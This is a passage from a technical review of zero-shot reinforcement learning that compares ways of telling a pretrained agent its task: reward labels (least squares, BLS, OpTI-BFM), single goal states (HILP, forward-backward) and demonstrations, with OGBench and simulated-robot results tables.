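Most of the evidence comes from OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot must reach a place in a maze or a robot arm must handle objects. The rewards are sparse, so only states at the goal score highly. Tu and colleagues gave least squares and BLS the same 10,000 labelled states and tested agents with five kinds of features. Two of these are new to this report: ICVF, which learns features from passively recorded behaviour, and TD-JEPA, which learns them by predicting long-term changes in its own features. The table gives average success rates in percent over nine groups of tasks, for agents that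 receive body readings and for agents that receive camera images.

| Features | Least squares, body readings | BLS, body readings | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Every average went up, though by very different amounts. Some individual tasks account for much of the gain. With TD-JEPA features, success at moving one cube rose from 20.3% to 55.9%, and with HILP features, success with two cubes rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. In these cases the agent had a working policy that least squares failed to select. Some results got worse. For example, the forward-backward agent fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in one large maze. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

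On a few tasks, neither method found a z that worked well. In one image-based maze, none of the five agents scored above 0.1% with either method, and in the two-cube task with images, the best score was 3.5%. BLS only searches among policies the agent already has, and it stays fairly close to the least-squares answer, so these agents most likely had no useful policy to find, a problem that better inference can't fix.

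The clearest evidence that translation error can be the main problem comes from a test by Tu and colleagues. They trained HILP agents with different feature dimensions (the number of entries in φ and z) on one maze and kept the number of labels the same.

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, % success | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
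| BLS, % success | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

An agent with 500 features succeeded 9.2% of the time with least squares and 79.6% of the time with BLS. Both runs used the same networks, so the larger agents could still cross the maze when given a better z. A likely reason least squares did so poorly is that, with hundreds of weights, it fits chance patterns in the sample, especially when few labelled states are at the goal. More features can express more rewards, as adding x² did in the corridor, but they also make it easier to choose a bad z.

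### Comparisons with other methods

A goal-conditioned agent is a natural comparison for tasks like these, because it trains only on reaching goals and, at test time, receives the goal state itself instead of thousands of labels. Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches using HILP, which supports both. The goal-conditioned agent succeeded 37.7% of the time, against 31.1% for least squares and 39.1% for BLS. BLS did better on several mazes, and the goal-conditioned agent did better on some of the robot-arm tasks. With only three seeds, the overall difference between these two is too small to call either one better. But the result does mean that an agent that infers its goal from labels can do about as well as one that receives the goal directly.

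Asadulaev and colleagues proposed another method, ZOL, earlier in 2026. It also works from existing labels, but only with forward-backward agents. ZOL weights each labelled state by F·B, the estimated ratio of π_z's visits there to the state's share of the data, and searches for a z with a high estimated reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to the paths in the data. With an exact table of visits, this kind of calculation would solve the corridor example, since 10 visits to s1 are worth 10 and the visits on the right are worth 8. In practice, the ratios are only as accurate as F and B.

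Tu and colleagues found that ZOL averaged 40.2% on OGBench and least squares 40.8%, but the two methods succeeded on different tasks. ZOL reached 33.5% on a task with several objects where least squares reached 7.6%, and scored 18 points lower than least squares in one of the mazes. BLS can centre its trust region on the ZOL answer instead of the least-squares one. This raised the average to 44.3%, compared with 44.8% when BLS started from least squares. ZOL's developers did not run this comparison, and competing methods often do worse when other people run them.

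ReLA and LoLA, which practise each new task for 20 labelled episodes, also did worse than BLS. Averaged over the five kinds of features, ReLA reached 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, compared with 35.1% for BLS and 28.7% for plain least squares.

### Dense rewards and the weight λ

When most states carry some reward, as in walking or running tasks, BLS helps less. Tu and colleagues tested 20 such tasks with a walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a point that moves around a plane. They put the top 5% of labels in the high group. When results were averaged over four kinds of features, BLS improved 18 of the 20 tasks and raised the mean return from 563 to 619 out of 1,000.

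Most of that gain came from the moving point, whose average score over eight tasks rose from 416 to 518. The cheetah went from 570 to 617, the four-legged robot from 633 to 655, and the walker from 780 to 786. With forward-backward features, the 12 tasks for the three robots gained less than 9 points on average. Least squares already did reasonably well on these tasks, the ones most earlier papers used.

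BLS made a larger difference on a simulated humanoid with 45 tasks. It improved results on 42 of them for FB-CPR, a forward-backward agent trained alongside recordings of human movement. Across five trained copies of the agent, the average return, measured as a share of what an expert achieves, rose from 0.496 to 0.648. But least squares is a weak baseline on this robot. Multiplying each term in the forward-backward average by e^(10r), so that high labels count far more, scores 0.613 without BLS. Starting BLS from that answer raised the score to 0.700. In the corridor example above, the same weighting also sends the agent left.

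The best λ depends on the task. Tu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 300 and found that small values work best for sparse rewards and large ones for dense rewards. On OGBench they fixed one value per kind of feature and type of input, ranging from 0.3 to 20. The forward-backward agent used 0.3 with body readings and 20 with images. For dense tasks they chose λ so that the new z pointed in nearly the same direction as the old one (cosine similarity 0.95). Anyone applying BLS to a new agent therefore has to know roughly what kind of reward to expect, and probably needs a few tasks with known scores to set λ.

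The threshold matters less than you might expect from the corridor. On the 20 dense tasks with TD-JEPA features, BLS improved the mean return at every threshold from the top 1% to the top 50% of labels. The search makes 500 small adjustments to z, which takes under 1.5 seconds on a single graphics card, and it runs once, before the agent starts to act.

### What least squares assumes about the reward

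*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) partly explains why least squares became the standard even though BLS can easily beat it. Ollivier assumes that tasks come from some probability distribution and asks which policy has the highest average return for each z. Many rewards share the same z, and he proves that the best policy for each z is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards.

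Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number with mean 0 (white noise), so a reward in one state carries no information about any other. Then the reward functions that least squares maps to the same z average to exactly φ(s)·z. Computing z by least squares and maximizing φ(s)·z is therefore the best strategy on average, given the features.

Real tasks are seldom like that. If every task in the corridor had one rewarded state, least squares would give lines with slopes of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for s1 to s4. Anyone who knew there was only one rewarded state could tell from the slope which it was. A standard agent can't use this information because it treats z as a reward that really is a straight line, so it goes to one end. Ollivier makes the general point that under a prior of single goals, it is enough for each state to have different features. This suggests that the limit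 at s2 comes from how the agent was trained to use z as well as from the features. BLS can't remove this limit because it doesn't change the policies.

Ollivier's result also implies a limitation that remains however well z is computed. The best policy for a given z always maximizes the average of the possible rewards, even when the actual reward is very uncertain. Suppose the person has labelled s2 and s3 with 0, and the real reward is equally likely to be 1 at s1 or 1 at s4. An agent that must commit to a policy at s2 does best by going to s1 and staying there, which earns 10 half the time, for an average of 5. An agent that can see the reward when it arrives could go to s1 and leave if there was no reward. If the reward is at s4, this agent would get there on the fourth step and earn 7.3, so its average would be about 8.6.

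Ollivier writes that the standard set-up "leaves no space for uncertainties on r", because it assumes the reward is fully known before the agent acts. He suggests that methods trained to adapt are probably better when the reward is not fully specified.

### Collecting labels by acting

In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) keep the pretrained agent but do not assume that the reward is known. Their method, OpTI-BFM, starts with no reward labels. The agent acts, receives a label for each state it visits, and updates its estimate of the task after every step. The method does not need access to the pretraining data, which might be private.

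The estimate is a least-squares fit to the labels so far, with a small penalty on large weights that keeps the calculation stable when there are few labels:

ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(s)r(s), where V = I + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and the sums run over the visited states. V also records what the agent has learned so far. It grows in the directions of the features the agent has seen, and stays small in other directions. The method uses it to draw a confidence set around ẑ, which contains every z that satisfies

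(z − ẑ)ᵀ V (z − ẑ) ≤ β².

A larger β gives a larger set. As labels arrive, the set shrinks most in the directions the agent has explored.

The agent then chooses optimistically. For each policy it computes the highest return that any reward in the set would give it, and follows the policy for which this figure is largest. Since ψ·z is the return of a policy, this highest return has a simple form:

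ψ·ẑ + β √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

The first part is the return under the current estimate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for policies that lead to unfamiliar features. Without the bonus, the agent could settle on a mediocre policy and never collect the labels that would correct its estimate.

Suppose the person in the corridor wants rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 at s1 to s4, and the agent starts at s2 with no labels. With β = 4, it chooses between its two useful policies, going to the left end or the right end, as follows.

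| Step | Starts at | Optimistic return, left end | Optimistic return, right end | Lands at | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s2 | 40 | 123 | s3 | 1 |
| 2 | s3 | 37 | 66 | s4 | 0 |
| 3 | s4 | 35 | 36 | s4 | 0 |
| 4 | s4 | 35 | 28 | s3 | 1 |
| 5 | s3 | 38 | 27 | s2 | 2 |
| 6 | s2 | 41 | 27 | s1 | 3 |

The agent goes right at first because the features there are larger, so the return is more uncertain. Two labels of 0 at s4 shrink the bonus until the left end looks more promising. After six steps the estimated slope is −0.47 and the true slope is −1, but the policy depends only on the sign. The agent earns a total of about 21, compared with 30 if it had known the task. The shortfall comes from starting without labels, and it occurs only once because the agent can carry its estimate into the next episode.

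### How much the agent can lose while it learns

In a linear bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options. Each option has a known list of numbers, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. Rupf and colleagues show that task inference becomes this problem when the zero-shot agent is well trained. The options are the policies π_z, the numbers are their successor features from the starting state, and the weights are the task vector. The team could therefore adapt existing linear bandit algorithms and their guarantees. Their agent has an advantage over an ordinary bandit player because it sees the reward for each step as well as the total.

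The guarantee limits expected regret, the total return that the agent loses over n episodes compared with an agent that knew the right z from the start. If z has d entries, expected regret grows no faster than d√n, up to constants and logarithms. Running four times as many episodes therefore roughly doubles the limit on the total loss and halves the limit on the average loss per episode.

This holds if the successor features and policies are exact, the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the agent finds the best optimistic choice exactly. It also covers a slower version of the method, which changes z only between episodes. Rupf and colleagues work out what happens when the first two conditions fail. If the features can't express the reward, the bound gains a term proportional to n, so a fixed loss per episode may remain however many labels the agent collects. This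 is the same translation error as at s2. Errors in the successor features add a term that grows faster than n, so over a long run the bound exceeds any loss the agent could actually suffer and gives no information.

OpTI-BFM does better in tests than this theory guarantees. Rupf and colleagues tested it with a forward-backward agent on 12 tasks for the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the same agent given a z computed from 50,000 labelled states in the pretraining data. Changing z at every step worked faster than changing it once per episode, although the guarantee covers only the once-per-episode version. The team chose β separately for each robot based on the scores, but it tried only three values and found that the method was not very sensitive to them.

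A person labelling states by eye at five seconds each would still need almost seven hours for 5,000 labels. In a further version, the agent asks for a label only when it would shrink the confidence set by more than some threshold. On the easier tasks, this cut the number of labels by more than a factor of ten without hurting performance, which would reduce the labelling time to about 40 minutes. The agent takes more steps to collect the same number of labels, so the better version depends on whether steps or labels are harder to get.

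Because the agent keeps receiving labels, it can also adapt when a person changes what she wants. Rupf and colleagues changed the walker's target speed during a single long episode. The basic method adjusted slowly because it still counted old labels, but a version that gave them less weight tracked the new speed. When that version discounted old labels too much, it never became certain enough about the task and sometimes settled on poor behaviour.

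Exploration can take the agent to places nobody would want it to go. In a maze test with a single rewarded area, the robot travelled through the whole maze before it found the reward and began to exploit it. In a simulation this only wastes time. Ordinary least squares avoids these trips because it uses data that others have already collected.

### Agents trained to adapt

Ollivier's alternative, meta-reinforcement learning, trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to work out a new task from experience. Designers normally have to supply the rewards for all the training tasks. OpTI-BFM also learns its task by acting, so Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) could compare it directly with meta-reinforcement learning in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

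Their test world was a grid of 81 coloured cells, each with its own reward. When the grid's layout stayed the same, the zero-shot agent adapted to new rewards, though its performance was still levelling off after six episodes. It may have been slower than the robots in Rupf and colleagues' tests because it had 81 independent rewards to learn, and the regret bound also depends on the number of unknown weights. The meta-learning agent needed a wide variety of training rewards to do well on new ones, and overfitted when it had only a few.

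The zero-shot agent's performance collapsed when the layout varied between training worlds. A task vector describes what the person wants, but not which world the agent is in. Suppose the left and right controls are swapped in half of all corridors. The agent could know that it should go to s1 and still not know which control to use. If it trained on both kinds of corridor without knowing which was which, it would learn a compromise that suits neither. Grigsby and colleagues added a network that infers how the current world works from the agent's recent steps, and gave its output to the policy along with the state. This restored much of the lost performance.

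The full method, MetaBFM, trains a single policy with two adjustable settings. With one combination, the policy maximizes φ(s)·z like an ordinary zero-shot agent, and OpTI-BFM updates z from the labels. With another, it seeks out unfamiliar states, which helps it find rare rewards. With a third, it follows the rewards that the designers supplied during training, like a normal meta-learning agent. On the grid, starting with exploration and then switching beat the plain zero-shot setting when rewards were sparse.

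The clearest comparison is on the walker, where Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 body variations with a reward only for walking. MetaBFM in its reward-following setting walked about as well as the ordinary meta-learning agent, and its zero-shot setting did noticeably worse. On walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch, the ordinary agent failed to follow the new reward, while the zero-shot setting kept improving for many more episodes than the two in each training trial. Training on known rewards therefore gives better performance on similar tasks, while inferring z helps on tasks the designers didn't anticipate.

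A harder test used 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, 45 of them for training. MetaBFM matched the meta-learning agent on the training tasks but failed on the five new ones in both the reward-following and zero-shot settings. Grigsby and colleagues then gave it simpler new tasks, in which the arm had to move to a hidden target position in any of the 50 environments. Performance in the zero-shot setting kept improving with more episodes, while performance in the other settings stayed near chance. The arm had already visited all of these targets while exploring, so the agent only had to find out which of its existing behaviours the person wanted.

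## A single goal state

A person who knows which state the agent should reach can supply that one state, as a list of joint angles and positions or as a picture, instead of scoring thousands of states. The agent then needs a rule that turns the state into a task vector. HILP uses a direction in feature space, while forward-backward agents treat the goal as a reward on a single state.

### Distance as travel time

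Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, trained HILP in two stages. In the first, a network learns features for which

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ ≈ d*(s, g).

The left side is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and d*(s, g) is the fewest steps in which any policy can get from s to g. Nobody has to measure d*. If an agent loses 1 point on every step before it reaches g, its best total is −d*(s, g). The program learns that total from recorded paths, as it would learn any other value, but it forces the prediction into the form −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖. (It also discounts later steps, so the match with travel time is only approximate.)

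The second stage trains one policy for every direction. The program draws a random z of length 1, and a step from s to s′ earns (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, which measures how far the step went in the direction z. To reach a goal g, the agent points z at it:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖.

Because s changes as the agent moves, it recomputes z on the way.

The distances between the corridor's features (1, x) already match the number of steps between states: φ(s1) and φ(s4) are 3 apart, and the walk takes three steps. If the goal is s2, an agent at s1 gets z = (0, 1) and steps right, while an agent at s4 gets z = (0, −1) and walks left. Both reach s2, but no single fixed z would work from both starting states. HILP has the same two useful policies as before and gains only by switching between them.

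Park and his co-authors prove that this rule finds a shortest path if the errors are small. Suppose every distance in feature space is within ε_e of the true travel time, and every step lands within ε_d of the point one unit along the line to the goal. If 4ε_e + ε_d < 1, each step is optimal. An optimal step shortens the remaining travel time by exactly 1, and the errors can change that figure by at most 4ε_e + ε_d, which is less than 1. Travel times are whole numbers, so the figure must still be 1. The proof covers a policy that picks the best single next step, but the trained policy maximizes a discounted sum over many steps.

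Some worlds don't fit into such a space. If we join the ends of the corridor to make a ring, s1 and s3 are two steps apart and s2 and s4 are each one step from both, so φ(s2) and φ(s4) must both lie halfway between φ(s1) and φ(s3). That puts them at the same point, although s2 and s4 are two steps apart. Distances in the space are also the same in both directions, but a robot can drop off a ledge much faster than it can climb back up.

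### Tests of HILP's goal formula

Park and colleagues tested HILP on a four-legged robot in mazes of two sizes and on a robot arm rearranging a kitchen. The table gives scores out of 100, each averaged over two datasets. The last column gives the scores of an ordinary goal-conditioned agent, which trains only on reaching goals.

| Task | Forward-backward | Laplacian | HILP | HILP with planning | Goal-conditioned |
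|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 | 56 |
| Maze twice that size | 0 | 0 | 22 | 55 | 41 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 41 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Kitchen, camera images | not tested | 47 | 58 | 53 | 58 |

Planning here means choosing a nearer target. At every step, the program searches 50,000 recorded states for one roughly halfway to the goal, then for one halfway to that state, and then halves the distance once more. The agent therefore heads for a point about an eighth of the way to the goal. This helps most in the bigger maze, probably because a straight line in feature space is less reliable over long distances. The search needs only arithmetic on stored features, but Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning from their definition of zero-shot, so this version may not qualify as zero-shot.

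The zero scores are weak evidence against the other features, because the forward-backward agent used a different learning algorithm from HILP. It also did better than HILP in Tu and colleagues' later tests on OGBench, where both agents inferred the task from labels.

A test with a simulated arm compares a goal with reward labels more directly. The arm has to reach one of four corners, and the maximum return is 250. On three datasets, HILP averaged 59, 17 and 9 with labels, and 79, 33 and 61 with a goal state and the direction formula. The team trained the two versions with different settings, so the formula may not explain the whole gap. They also chose the goal by finding the recorded state with the highest reward, so the goal version still required rewards.

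### A goal as a reward on one state

For an agent with other features, a person can write the goal as a reward of 1 at g and 0 everywhere else, and then use the formulas for labelled states. Only g contributes to the average E[φr], which is therefore ρ(g)φ(g), where ρ(g) is the share of the data at g. Least squares gives

z = ρ(g) · E[φφᵀ]⁻¹φ(g).

Multiplying z by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so we can drop ρ(g) and use z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹φ(g). This also solves the problem of rare rewards, where a random sample of reward labels may miss the goal. The formula needs only the goal's features and an average over unlabelled data.

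For a forward-backward agent, the average E[Br] is ρ(g)B(g), so z = B(g), the formula Touati and colleagues give for reaching a state. Least squares on the agent's rescaled features φ = C⁻¹B gives the same z, because E[φφᵀ]⁻¹φ(g) = C·C⁻¹B(g) = B(g). The agent's value for an action is then F(s, a, z)·B(g), which estimates how often π_z will visit g, relative to how common g is in the data. A perfect agent would therefore spend as much discounted time at the goal as it could.

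It is tempting to skip the correction and use φ(g) itself as z. In the corridor, φ(s2) = (1, 1) gives rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at s1 to s4, so the agent goes to s4. With the correction,

z = (2.8 × 1 − 1.2 × 1, −1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = (1.6, −0.4),

and the rewards are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. This is four times the earlier fit to a reward at s2, and the agent goes to s1. The table shows where each rule sends the agent.

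| Goal | φ(g) used directly | With the correction | Direction recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | no preference | s1 | s1 |
| s2 | s4 | s1 | s2 |
| s3 | s4 | s4 | s3 |
| s4 | s4 | s4 | s4 |

The correction fixes s1 but can't help with the two middle states, because a straight line can't peak at either of them. The remaining failure is translation error, since the person named the right state and the agent maximized the reward it was given.

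### Agents that take the goal as input

A goal-conditioned agent avoids this error because it doesn't use a task vector. Its policy network takes the current state and the goal state as inputs. Training typically uses a later state on a recorded path as the goal and gives the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reaches that state. In the corridor, the network would take s2 directly as the goal.

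An agent that takes only a goal state accepts only reaching tasks. It cannot be told to walk at a steady speed or keep away from an area, because no single state specifies either task. HILP accepts both goals and reward labels, although distortions in φ can affect its goal formula.

Even without translation error, agent error can be large. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested six goal-conditioned agents on mazes, robot arms and a drawing game. HIQL, an agent that first picks an intermediate target, reached 91% of its goals in a large maze but only 12% in a small button puzzle. GCIQL, which learns values for goals with implicit Q-learning, reached 34% in the same maze and 95% in the puzzle. No agent ever succeeded at arranging four cubes from body readings. Results also depended heavily on the data. One agent moved a single cube correctly 99% of the time when the recorded actions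 contained noise, but only 6% of the time when they did not.

The results also depend on how many goals a test includes. In an older version of the large maze with one fixed start and goal, GCIQL scored 64% and another agent, QRL, scored 37%. In OGBench's version, which averages over five goals, GCIQL scored 34% and QRL scored 75%. The datasets also differ, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about HILP's large-maze scores, which come from the older version.

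### What a goal leaves unsaid

A goal state describes one moment, so the designers of the agent settle everything else.

A goal state doesn't specify the route to it, so the route can depend on the discount factor γ, a setting that the person who chose the goal may never have seen. For example, some OGBench mazes contain teleporters that send the robot to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Suppose a teleporter route takes 5 steps and works two times out of three, while the safe route takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted chance of arriving is 0.39 by teleporter and 0.12 by the safe route, so the agent takes the teleporter. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.63 and 0.82, so it takes the safe route. In practice, some agents also overestimate their chance of a good exit. HIQL succeeded 91% of the time in a maze without teleporters and 42% of the time in one of the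 same size with them.

Goal-conditioned agents usually learn to arrive in as few steps as possible, which is wrong for a robot carrying a full tray. A goal state can include a speed, but only at the instant the agent reaches it. Park and colleagues compared HILP, which used reward labels, with a goal-conditioned agent whose goal was the recorded state with the highest reward, on standing, walking and running tasks. These are the returns out of 1,000 on the RND data.

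| Task | Goal-conditioned | HILP with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: stand | 812 | 800 |
| Walker: run | 166 | 401 |
| Cheetah: walk | 281 | 823 |
| Cheetah: run | 65 | 262 |
| Four-legged: stand | 910 | 810 |
| Four-legged: run | 435 | 393 |

One state describes standing well, and the goal-conditioned agent did as well as HILP or better at it. A snapshot of a cheetah in mid-stride describes walking poorly. The four-legged robot's running score is an exception, but untrained random features scored 458 there, so that task may be easy on this data. Part of the gap on the cheetah probably comes from differences between the agents, and the gap was narrower on some of the other datasets.

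A full goal state specifies where every object should end up, but it doesn't forbid moving objects along the way. In an OGBench puzzle, pressing a button also flips the colours of its neighbours, so the arm has to change some buttons and later restore them. That is fine in a puzzle but riskier on a shelf of glasses. OGBench scores only whether the agent reaches the goal, so its scores don't measure how much the agent disturbs on the way.

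**Whether to stay.** OGBench ends the episode as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so an agent that runs through the goal gets the same score as one that stops there. Tests that turn the goals into rewards can also end the episode on arrival, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026). The methods' formulas differ on whether the agent should stay. A forward-backward agent with z = B(g) earns reward on every visit, so it should stay if it can. HILP's direction at the goal is zero divided by zero, so it gives the agent no instruction there. If the goal is a robot in mid-stride, no policy can stay there, and the best an agent can do under a reward given only at that state is to keep coming back.

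In OGBench, a goal is a complete state. For a robot in a maze, that includes the angle of every joint, though the person probably cares only about the robot's location. Someone still has to choose the other values. In the HILP maze tests, Park and colleagues combined the target position with the body readings from the first state in the dataset. The kitchen goals combined the desired object positions with the arm's first recorded pose. These goals therefore specified a pose that nobody wanted, and the more accurately the agent interpreted them, the more effort it might spend on matching that pose.

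### Partial goals

The designer can leave the made-up details out of the goal input. OGBench has a variant that supplies only what counts for success, such as the robot's position in the maze. But the designer has to choose what to include before training, so the agent can't later accept a goal about its pose.

A zero-shot agent can treat a partial goal as a set of states rather than a single state. If the reward is 1 at every state in the set and 0 elsewhere, the forward-backward formula makes z proportional to the average of B over the recorded states in the set. For the goal "be at this spot, in any pose", that average covers all recorded visits to the spot. The person needs a rule that picks out those states, but doesn't need to score each one.

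Averaging the features of several goals can fail when the agent may reach any of them. Suppose the agent may go to either end of the corridor. The average of φ(s1) and φ(s4) is (1, 1.5), which the least-squares correction turns into (1, 0). This gives a reward of 1 everywhere, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. If HILP heads for the average instead, it goes right from s2 and left from s3, so it keeps stepping back and forth between them. Measuring the distance to each end separately and heading for the nearer one solves the problem, but the agent then needs the two goals as a list.

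### Goals given as pictures

A photograph of the goal is often easier to supply than a list of joint angles. The agent compares the photograph with its own camera images, so the features have to come from images too. In the kitchen, HILP scored about the same from pictures (58) as from body readings (60). OGBench's results vary much more. HIQL moved a single cube to its goal 89% of the time from pictures and 15% from body readings, but in the large maze it succeeded 53% of the time from pictures and 91% from body readings. No agent controlling a humanoid succeeded more than 1% of the time from pictures in any maze.

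The pictures in these tests are also unusually informative. Park and colleagues coloured the floor of the OGBench mazes so that an image reveals the robot's location, and made the arm transparent so that it never hides a cube. An ordinary photograph of a kitchen may not show the inside of a drawer, and a still image doesn't show speed. A photograph also includes many details the person doesn't care about, such as the position of the arm. OGBench doesn't specifically test whether agents can handle new objects, so its scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would do with a photograph of a cup that never appeared in its training data.

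## Demonstrations

No single goal state can describe walking, but a user can give the agent a recording of a walk, called a demonstration. The usual methods for learning from demonstrations train a new network for each task, which takes hours. A zero-shot agent has already learned its policies, so a program only needs to find the task vector z whose policy behaves like the expert (the person or program that made the recording).

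Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, worked out several ways to imitate demonstrations with a forward-backward agent. All of them use only the trained agent and the matrix C, the average of BBᵀ from the section on reward samples, without needing a reward or the pretraining data.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning looks for a policy that makes the expert's recorded actions likely. With a pretrained agent, the program can leave the networks alone and search over z:

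L(z) = −E[Σ ln π_z(a_t | s_t)].

Here a_t is the action the expert took in state s_t, the sum runs over the steps of a demonstration, and E averages over demonstrations. The program makes small changes to z until L is low, a process that takes about a minute.

This method needs the expert's actions, so it can't use a recording that contains only states. Small errors in the actions could also add up to a large difference in where the agent goes. Pirotta and colleagues prove that, when the recording is typical of the expert's long-run behaviour, the mismatch in the states visited is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average mismatch in actions. That factor is 50 for their simulated robots, where γ is 0.98.

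### Rewarding the expert's states

Another method treats the recording as a set of reward labels. If ρ_e(s) is the share of the demonstration spent at s, and ρ(s) is the share of the pretraining data there, the made-up reward is ρ_e(s)/ρ(s). It is high where the expert went more often than the data did. In the forward-backward formula z = E[B(s)r(s)], the two ρ's cancel, which leaves

z = the average of B(s) over the expert's states.

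A demonstration that contains a single state g gives z = B(g), the goal formula from the previous section. The calculation needs no actions or search and takes less than five seconds.

A variant uses the reward ρ_e/(ρ + ρ_e), which can never exceed 1. Its formula is

z = C(C + C_e)⁻¹ × the average of B(s) over the expert's states,

where C_e is the average of BBᵀ over the demonstration.

Both averages ignore the order of the states. This did little harm on the simulated robots because each state includes velocities, which show which way the body is moving. When states contain only positions, Pirotta and colleagues suggest training B on pairs of successive states instead.

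### Matching what comes next

Feature matching compares the features that F predicts for π_z from a given state with those the expert met from there. The program searches for the z that minimizes

E‖C·F(s_t, z) − (B(s_{t+1}) + γB(s_{t+2}) + γ²B(s_{t+3}) + …)‖²,

with the average taken over the states of the demonstration. The search takes about three minutes and doesn't need actions. A close relative, distribution matching, compares the discounted visits themselves instead of their features. For a forward-backward agent the two are nearly the same, because the agent ignores whatever B leaves out.

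A further version checks one step at a time whether the prediction at s_t equals B(s_{t+1}) plus γ times the prediction at s_{t+1}, instead of adding up the rest of the recording. The agent learned its successor measure with the same one-step check. This version takes about four minutes.

### Following the recording as a moving goal

The last method doesn't look for a single z. At step t the agent heads for the state that the expert reached k steps later:

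z_t = B(s_{t+k}).

Pirotta and colleagues used k = 10 in their main tests. The agent changes policy at every step, so it can copy behaviour that no single π_z produces. But it can follow only one demonstration, has no instructions after the recording ends, and doesn't learn a policy it could use from other starting points. The goal also advances with time, even if the agent has fallen behind.

The idea is older than forward-backward agents. In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation*, Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2018) let robots explore without supervision and trained a network to output the actions that lead from one camera image to another. At test time an expert supplied only a sequence of images, such as the stages of tying a knot. The robot pursued each image in turn, and a second network detected when it was close enough to move on. Often several actions have the same result (a robot stuck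 in a corner goes nowhere whether it turns or drives forward), so the researchers also compared the predicted outcomes of actions during training. This raised the success rate at knot tying from 36% to 60%. They called the method zero-shot because the robot never saw an expert's actions, in training or at test time.

### Results from one demonstration

Pirotta and colleagues tested the methods on 21 tasks: eight in a maze, five for the walker, and four each for the cheetah and the four-legged robot. The expert for each task was an ordinary agent trained on that task's reward. The forward-backward agents learned from the RND exploration data, and each method received one demonstration. The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the expert's.

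| Method | Needs actions | Time per task | All tasks | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning over z | yes | 1 min | 68.2 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 76.4 |
| Average of B | no | under 5 s | 68.8 | 69.9 | 66.2 | 61.3 | 77.2 |
| Average of B, capped reward | no | under 5 s | 68.5 | 74.6 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Feature matching | no | 3 min | 50.9 | 39.3 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 57.4 |
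| Feature matching, step by step | no | 4 min | 59.1 | 48.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 70.6 |
| Moving goal | no | under 5 s | 76.6 | 88.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 | 78.5 |
| Moving goal, goal-conditioned agent | no | under 5 s | 72.3 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 45.3 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary cloning | yes | 3 h 14 min | 30.9 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| TD3-IL | yes | 7 h 3 min | 70.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 80.5 |

TD3-IL is the strongest method that trains from scratch. It gives a reward of 1 to the expert's transitions and 0 to all others, then runs a full reinforcement learning algorithm. The average of B nearly matched it in a few seconds. Several other baselines did much worse, including DemoDICE, which took 13 hours and scored 11.9%.

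The moving goal had the highest overall score because of the maze, which supplies eight of the 21 tasks. On the three robots it did about as well as the average of B. In one maze task, the agent has to reach a room by the long way round and loses points for taking the other direction. The expert scored 666, the moving goal 544, cloning over z 156 and the average of B −77. On the version of the task where any route counts, the average of B scored 817, slightly more than the expert, so it conveyed the expert's destination but not the route.

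Cloning over z depends on where the search starts. Pirotta and colleagues started from the average of B, and the score fell from 68.2% to 19.1% when they started from a random z instead.

One demonstration seems to convey about as much as thousands of reward labels. With the average of B, the four-legged robot's mean return was 728, against 606 for the forward-backward agent with 10,000 labels in the 2022 test. On the four walker tasks shared by both tests, the mean was 598 with a demonstration and 654 with labels. The comparison is rough because the tests used different trained agents. The demonstrations were also unusually good, because they came from agents that had already mastered the task and listed every joint angle and speed. No person could supply that for a four-legged body, though recordings of people or generated videos can sometimes be used instead.

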